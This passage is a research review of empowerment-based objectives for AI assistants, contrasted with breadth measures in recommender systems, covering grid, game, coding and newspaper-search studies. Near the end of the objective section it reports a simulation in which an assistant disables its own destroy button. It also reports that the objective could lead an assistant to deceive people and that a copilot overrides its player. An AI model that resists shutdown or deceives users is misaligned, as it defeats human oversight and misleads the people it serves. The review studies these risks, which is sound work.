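Most breadth objectives reward what people see or use, but empowerment rewards what they could do. Evidence that people ignore unfamiliar recommendations therefore doesn't show that options are worthless, because an option can be valuable even when nobody uses it, as a fire exit is. The successes of breadth objectives don't easily carry over to empowerment either. Taobao's customers clicked on more of the products it counted as serendipitous, which showed that they liked some of what they saw, but not that they valued being able to choose.

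An assistant's mistakes can also do far more harm than a recommender's. A listener can skip a disliked song in seconds, but an assistant might open a line of credit for someone who struggles with debt, or clear a shelf by throwing away something the person needed. Recommender experiments contain almost no errors this serious. Swearingen and Sinha's users were more open to unfamiliar items when these were free, so it is reasonable to infer that people would want less unrequested breadth from an assistant whose mistakes waste their money or time, although that study did not involve assistants.

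A recommender usually doesn't change the rest of the catalogue. Someone who dislikes its recommendations can still search for a film, ask a friend or use another service. An assistant that acts in the world can change which options exist. If it moves a heavy cabinet to clear one doorway, it may block another, including for people who never agreed to its help. So evidence from recommenders probably understates both how much good and how much harm such an assistant could do.

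The sources of error also differ. A recommender mainly risks misreading people's tastes, but an assistant calculating empowerment needs a model of what people's actions would lead to, including actions they have never taken. If the model is wrong, the assistant might count an option as available when it isn't. Clicks would not reveal this error if the person never tried that option.

### An objective based on attainable goals

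*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) proposes a way to reward options that tries to fix some of these problems. It replaces channel capacity with a count of the goals a person could achieve. A goal is a set of states that the person might want the world to be in, such as all the states in which she is at home. For each possible goal, the assistant estimates the probability that she would reach it if she were trying to, with a discount for delay. Heitzig and Potham call this her capability for that goal, and combine the capabilities into a measure of her power:

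power = log₂ (sum over possible goals of capability^ζ)

The designer sets ζ (zeta) above 1, which gives more weight to goals that a person can achieve reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. If she is certain to achieve any of eight goals she chooses, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If her chance of achieving each one is 50 per cent, each counts as 0.5² = 0.25. The sum is then 8 × 0.25 = 2, and her power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, the same as with two certain goals.

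The assistant uses a list of goals that people in general might have, which a designer could draw from a large language model, and never tries to find out which goal a particular person has. Heitzig and Potham argue that people's goals change and that nobody can identify them reliably from behaviour. If the list includes listening to each of eight genres, our listener still gets 3 bits although she wants only two or three of them. But the list can leave out distinctions that matter to nobody. With a single goal such as "the mugs are put away", the eight arrangements of mugs no longer count as eight options.

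#### People who make mistakes

Channel capacity takes no account of how well a person chooses. Heitzig and Potham include a model of human behaviour, so an option counts for less if people are likely to miss it or pick the wrong one. In one of their examples, an assistant decides how many options to put on a menu. Each option leads to a different goal, and the person picks the one she wants with probability

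r ÷ (r + k − 1)

where k is the number of options and r is how many times likelier she is to pick the right option than any particular wrong one. The best menu has about (r − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1) options. With r = 10 and ζ = 2, that is nine.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 77% | 1.24 | 2 |
| 9 | 56% | 1.47 | 3.17 |
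| 20 | 34% | 1.25 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 9% | −0.25 | 6.64 |

Empowerment keeps rising as the menu grows, but power starts to fall after nine options. This fall resembles choice overload but has a different cause. In the model, long menus are bad because people pick the wrong option, whereas the drawback for Bollen and colleagues' participants was the effort of choosing. The model also treats all wrong options as equally tempting, so it would not reproduce Willemsen and colleagues' finding that a varied set is easier to choose from than a uniform one of the same size. A more detailed model of human behaviour could include both effects.

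The best length also depends heavily on ζ. With ζ = 1.1, the menu would have 90 options, and with ζ = 3 it would have four or five. The designer, rather than the person reading the menu, chooses ζ, just as the designer chooses λ in maximal marginal relevance.

The same approach gives an assistant a reason to check before it acts. Suppose a person orders one of two irreversible actions, and has a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake each time she gives or confirms an order. With a small discount for delay (1 per cent per step), her capability is 0.89 if the assistant obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, because of the delay and the extra chance of error. This result is useful for an assistant that can delete files or spend money, though a music app doesn't need to ask for confirmation before it plays a song.

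#### Adding up across people

The objective combines the power of everyone whom the assistant affects:

aggregate power = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × power))

The designer sets ξ (xi) above 0, and higher values give more protection to people with the fewest options. With ξ = 1, two people's power combines as follows.

| First person (bits) | Second person (bits) | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.68 |
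| 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.997 |

An equal split scores higher than an unequal one with the same total. It even scores higher than giving the first person 10 bits (equivalent to 1,024 certain goals) and the second only 1. With ξ = 3, no gain for seven people who each have 1 bit can make up for taking an eighth person's only bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme but defend it as protecting minimal individual rights. The full objective also penalises uncertainty and large swings in power over time.

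This would discourage an assistant from reserving the meeting room every afternoon if that left her colleagues with few other options. The single-person formula for empowerment has no such protection, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* notes that the formula does not extend directly to several people who affect one another.

### Which breadth problems the objective would avoid

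The objective would most clearly reduce the problem of random variety. The player whose buttons produce random genres scores highly on diversity, but each genre has only a one in eight chance of playing when the listener wants it. With ζ = 2, the listener's power is log₂ (8 × 1/64) = −3 bits, lower than if the player always played jazz. The objective would also discourage menus too long for people to use, if its model of human mistakes is right.

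The problem with categories remains. Heitzig and Potham point out that the list of goals can distort the measure, because some goals come in many more variations than others. If a designer splits "listen to jazz" into eight subgenres, the number of goals the listener is certain to achieve rises from 8 to 15 and her power rises from 3 to 3.9 bits, although she can play the same music as before. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal instead. That removes the list, but the measure would then depend on how finely the assistant's model divides the world into states.

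It also doesn't ensure that the added options are ones a person wants. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant gradually learns which goals are likely and gives them more weight. This would help the listener who only cares about three genres. But if the assistant learns her goals from what she does, and what she does depends on the options it has made easy, it could narrow her options as feedback loops narrow a recommender's feed. This risk is an inference from the record of recommenders, and nobody has tested it on this objective.

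The objective also would not reflect people becoming more alike, because aggregate power depends only on how much each person could achieve. If four listeners could each play any of four songs, their power would be the same whether they all played the same two or each played a different one. Musicians would notice the difference, but the objective could reflect it only if it also counted the musicians and their goal of finding an audience.

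Some recommender effects fade after the platform stops making the recommendations, and the options an assistant provides could likewise disappear when it stops helping. Someone who can reach twenty goals with an assistant and two without it has few options of her own. As an optional addition to the objective, Heitzig and Potham suggest assuming that the assistant may stop working at any time, which would favor teaching people skills or leaving them lasting tools. They have not tested how well this would work.

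Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the objective could lead an assistant to deceive people about what others will do, if the false beliefs helped everyone achieve more of their goals. The invented popularity figures on the Brazilian book site show how easily broadening people's choices can involve deceiving them. As a possible remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose penalizing the assistant for letting people's beliefs about one another diverge from its own predictions.

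An assistant with this objective might also resist being switched off. If people have more power with its help than without it, destroying it would permanently reduce their power. A diversity score for playlists does not create this danger, and a listener tired of the recommendations can simply delete the app. Heitzig and Potham simulated a case in which a person had 100 bits of power with the assistant and 90 without it. The assistant left its pause button working but disabled the button that would destroy it, as long as the chance of being paused at each step was below about 1 in 11 and the chance of being destroyed was not negligible.

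## Evidence from AI assistants

Researchers have run only a few small tests of assistants rewarded for widening human options, with simulated people, video game players and programmers as the users. Studies of AI assistants in everyday use are much larger, but the companies behind those assistants did not reward them for widening users' options.

### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues first compared their option-rewarding assistant with one that estimates a person's goal. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a small grid. The assistant could move the blocks but was not given the person's destination. The goal-estimating assistant updated its estimate after each of the person's steps. The option-rewarding assistant simulated 1,000 possible futures and favoured moves that let the person and the blocks end up in a wider range of positions. The table gives the results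 of 100 trials that started with the person blocked in on all four sides.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximises the Diversity Bonus | 100% | 6.7 |

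The goal-guessing assistant failed when it put a block on top of the real goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues, so it never corrected the mistake. A real person would probably have complained. Even so, rewarding options protected against a wrong guess, though it led to a slower route. Variety plays a similar role in Peng and colleagues' model of recommendations.

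Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot shared the controls but could not see the flags. After 25 practice games, each person played 50 games with a copilot trained only to land and 50 with one that also received the Diversity Bonus. Du and colleagues varied the order so that practice would not favour either copilot. Players landed successfully in 33 per cent of games with the bonus and 17 per cent without it.

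The copilot with the bonus slowed the lander and kept it steady. Players' comments suggest that this gave them less control over the side thrusters, although most could work with it. They rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of survey questions. An assistant can therefore improve people's results without clearly making them feel more in control.

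When Du and colleagues set the weight on the bonus too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which made landing impossible. This is probably because a hovering craft can still go in more directions than a landed one. People usually want options so that they can eventually choose one and give up the rest, and a reward for options alone doesn't reflect this.

### Counting only the options people use

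*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) adapts the empowerment measure for more complicated settings. Ordinary empowerment measures how much a person's actions could affect what happens later, given the best possible mixture of actions. The paper's version, effective empowerment, uses only the actions the person actually tends to take.

Empowerment and effective empowerment differ a lot for the music player with eight buttons that each play a different genre. A listener who presses only two of the buttons, equally often, has an empowerment of 3 bits but an effective empowerment of 1 bit. If she always presses the jazz button, her effective empowerment is 0. Effective empowerment excludes options she never uses, such as a search box she likes to have just in case. This makes it closer to consumption diversity, and an assistant that relies on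 it could get into the same kind of feedback loop as a recommender trained on past behaviour.

Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, increasing effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum average level of success at whatever they are trying to do. One assumption is that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, which is unrealistic because people care about some states far more than others.

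They report that their method outperformed earlier ones on harder versions of the block-moving task and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Results from such simple game worlds can't show whether people would use a wider range of options in daily life.

### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

Programmers often use assistants that suggest the next piece of code. A long suggestion can contain a wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tried to train an assistant that stops before it reaches a decision. Their method, called Empower, creates training examples from finished programs in four steps:

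1. It picks a program and cuts it at a random point. The assistant will see only the text before the cut.
2. A language model estimates how likely each following piece of text is, given everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole stretch so far.
3. The method keeps the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold.
4. The assistant learns to write that stretch and then stop.

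The threshold is 2^(−η), where the designer chooses η (eta). With η = 0.32, the threshold is about 0.80. In this invented example, a programmer has just started a loop over a list of prices.

| Next piece of text | Its probability | Probability of the stretch so far |
|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket and colon | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| New line and indent | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The word "total" | 0.90 | 0.86 |
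| A rule for discounts | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The assistant would learn to write the first three pieces and leave the discount rule to the programmer. No one has to tell it what the program is for or rate its suggestions.

Predictable text is relevant to empowerment because it carries little information about what a program will do, so typing it gives the programmer little influence over the result. Choosing a discount rule, for example, affects the result much more than typing a closing bracket. When the assistant writes the predictable part, the programmer sooner reaches a point where what she writes next affects the program.

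However, the method measures unpredictability, which is only an upper limit on influence. A variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to how the program runs. A common but unsafe way of storing passwords may be easy to predict, so the assistant would write it without giving the programmer a reason to think about it. Some recommender metrics for unexpectedness have a similar flaw.

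Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant with other language models simulating the programmer. On 554 competition problems, one simulated programmer solved 17.6 per cent with an Empower assistant and 7.0 per cent with the best alternative version of the same assistant. But with a different programmer and assistant, the figures were 21.8 and 19.8 per cent, a gap about as large as the statistical uncertainty in each figure.

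Eighteen people each worked on one of two short Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The order of the assistants was random, and participants didn't know which was which. One was an Empower assistant, and the other was the same model without the Empower training, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

| | Empower | Comparison |
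|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length, in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Most people preferred the Empower assistant, but the reason is uncertain. It showed them only about a third as much text, calculated as the number of suggestions times their length, so they may just have liked being interrupted less. A comparison with an assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions, but stopped at random, would show whether it mattered where the Empower assistant stopped.

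The version in the human study was also much less cautious than the one in the simulations. Ellis and colleagues set η to 4, which lowers the threshold to about 0.06, because people in a pilot study tended to prefer that setting. At that threshold, the training text in the example above would include the discount rule, and a stretch could include three choices between equally likely alternatives before the cutoff. The study is therefore evidence for an assistant that writes less and stops sooner, but weaker evidence for one that leaves every real decision to the user.

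Neither human study measured whether people's choices became broader or followed people after the assistant was gone. The players all had to reach an assigned landing site and the programmers all had to pass the same tests, so they had little room to pursue something new. Recommender researchers have at least counted the genres people chose and, in some cases, checked again weeks later.

### What happens to bystanders

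An assistant can widen one person's options by narrowing someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated this in 400 randomly generated grids. Each grid contained a user, an assistant and a bystander the assistant was not trying to help. The user and bystander each walked towards their own goals, and boxes could block their way.

The researchers trained one kind of assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment and another to guess the user's goal. They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows the share of grids in which the bystander lost influence.

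| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for user's empowerment | Guessed user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Bystanders lost influence in different ways. In one grid, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because moving it would not have helped the user.

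Assistants with more abilities did not always do more harm. One that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it may be less likely to get in the bystander's way. Being able to freeze the bystander did harm mainly when the assistant guessed goals. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-guessing assistant treated the bystander's movements as a nuisance, while the empowerment calculation already modeled the bystander as moving at random.

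These percentages don't show how much influence bystanders lost, because a small fall counts the same as a large one. They also don't show whether bystanders lost influence on average, since those in the other grids may have gained. The baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the bystander alone can count as harmful.

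Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. Among 106 grids where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the joint reward increased it in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest. But users reached fewer of their own goals. Heitzig and Potham's objective also counts everyone the assistant affects, so it may face the same trade-off. No people took part in these simulations. The simulated bystanders never changed their behaviour when blocked, whereas real colleagues who kept losing a meeting room would complain or start booking earlier.

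### AI answers in a newspaper's search

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) reports the largest experiment on breadth and AI assistance, which the *Washington Post* ran with 37,561 readers between 1 October and 7 November 2024. When readers first searched the newspaper's site, the site randomly assigned them to see either the usual list of articles or the same list with an AI-written answer above it. The answer summarised and linked to up to five articles from the newspaper's archive.

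Lee and colleagues sorted the news into 58 topics and measured variety by the effective number of topics, which is *e* raised to the power of the entropy. Someone who reads equally about four topics scores 4, but would score less if they read mostly about one of them. They also measured how many readers encountered shared information, meaning the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the comparison group.

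| | Usual search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics, average reader | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Effective number of topics, all readers together | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Average reader's share on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| Readers reached by shared information | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| The same, counting only opened articles | 36.9% | 35.1% |

Each reader's news became more varied, and it also overlapped more with other readers' news. This can happen if, for example, one person reads only about sport, another reads only about politics, and an AI answer tells both about the economy. Each then has two topics instead of one, and they share one of them. Unlike in the diversity paradox, the range of topics across all readers also became broader.

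Most of the change depends on counting an AI answer as something the reader consumed. The answers account for 98 per cent of the increase in shared information. If only opened articles count, the concentration of each person's reading did not differ significantly. Those articles did shift towards less popular topics, and across all readers they were spread more evenly over topics.

Readers may ignore an answer that appears on the screen, but Lee and colleagues gave each answer the same weight as a whole article and assigned it the average topics of the articles it cited. A short answer that cites four articles, each on a different topic, therefore adds four topics to a reader's total, even if she reads only the first sentence. By this measure people consumed 82 per cent more information, but the number of words in the articles they opened and the answers they saw rose by only 14 per cent.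 They also spent 20 per cent more time on article and search pages, which suggests that many read some of the answers.

Selection affects the averages for individual readers, as it did in Spotify's podcast experiment. Lee and colleagues calculated variety only for people with at least two articles or answers, who made up about 30 per cent of the comparison group and 61 per cent of the group with AI answers. The gain of about one topic remained when they compared two randomly chosen items per person, but this doesn't remove differences between the readers who qualified in each group.

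The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, which also depended on how they classified the news. When they rebuilt the topic model from a different random starting point, the average reader gained 0.3 topics instead of 1, partly because the two models covered different articles and answers. On the same articles and answers, the models gave gains of about 0.4 and 0.5.

What readers did next is easier to interpret. People shown AI answers searched 29 per cent more often and opened 18 per cent fewer articles per search, so on average they opened about 6 per cent more articles each. The answers did not simply replace reading, at least on this site over a few weeks. But the experiment has no data on what people remembered, or on satisfaction and return visits, which Lee and colleagues leave to later work.

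### Disempowerment in everyday conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study defines disempowerment differently from the experiments that rewarded widening people's options. It considers a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone with plenty of options can therefore still be disempowered, for example if a chatbot has wrongly convinced her that her neighbours are spying on her.

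A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. An assistant confirming a delusion, for example, counts as severe potential.

| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
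| Signs that a person had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a person had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, software development | Under 1% |

Severe potential to distort people's value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort their beliefs, but each still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. In a typical case involving actions, people asked for complete messages to a partner or relative and sent them with little or no change. Some later regretted it and felt that the words weren't theirs. An assistant that writes such messages does nearly the opposite of the Empower assistant, which is meant to stop when a personal decision comes up.

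The rates are approximate. When Sharma and colleagues checked the AI ratings against human ones, over 95 per cent were within one level. This is a lenient test with only four levels, because a system that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The study probably undercounts signs of actual harm, since someone who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so.

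Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a thumbs-up more often than average. People chose whether to submit this feedback, and it doesn't prove that they like being disempowered. They might give more positive ratings to any conversation about their relationships, or to any assistant that agrees with them. Still, the finding is a reason not to rely on immediate approval when judging an assistant. Most people who had adopted distorted beliefs showed no regret, so they had no reason to complain. In Bahg and colleagues' experiment with imaginary aliens, people who had learned from a narrow selection were also confident in their wrong answers.

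Immediate ratings can also mislead in the other direction. Readers on the Brazilian book site were slightly less satisfied when labels drew them towards unfamiliar genres. A company that trained an assistant on such ratings could end up rewarding flattery and discouraging useful breadth. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes chose the more disempowering answer.

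Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users gave feedback on. The researchers don't know why. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. The study rated each conversation separately, so the data don't show whether any particular person became more dependent.

### Different outcomes over shorter periods

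Recommender researchers have mostly measured what people choose, while researchers who test assistants rewarded for widening people's options have measured whether people succeed at a task. The studies also differ in how long they followed people.

| Study | Participants | Time | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 20 players | 50 games per copilot | Successful landings, feeling of control |
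| Ellis and colleagues | 18 programmers | 15 minutes per assistant | Preference, code accepted and deleted |
| Yang and colleagues | Simulated people only | Short episodes | User's and bystander's influence |
| Lee and colleagues | 37,561 readers | Up to 38 days | Topics shown and read, searches |
| Electronic music study | 110 listeners | 12 weeks | Openness, attitudes, curiosity |
| MovieLens experiment | 1,859 users | 6 weeks, then 3 months | Logins, films saved, variety of films rated |

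Task success is in one way a better measure than clicks or logins, because a player who lands the spacecraft has clearly done what she was trying to do. But it can't show whether an assistant leads people to attempt things they would not otherwise have considered, or whether they value options they never use.

The assistant studies did not measure whether people could do more after the assistant was taken away. A programmer who has an assistant write the routine parts of her code might use the time to learn something harder, or might forget how to write them. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill isn't always disempowering, and give the example of people who use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. The loss matters more if the assistant might become unavailable or too expensive.

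These studies also did not measure whether users of an assistant rewarded for widening options become more alike. Thousands of programmers could each have more freedom to design their software and still end up with similar designs because the same model wrote the predictable parts. Studying this would require comparing many people's work, as recommender researchers compare what listeners or shoppers choose.

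A longer trial could randomly assign programmers either an Empower assistant or an ordinary one for several months while they work on their own projects. Researchers could count the kinds of project people started, compare designs across the group, and ask colleagues who share the code whether their own work had become easier or harder. They could then withdraw both assistants and see what people could still do.
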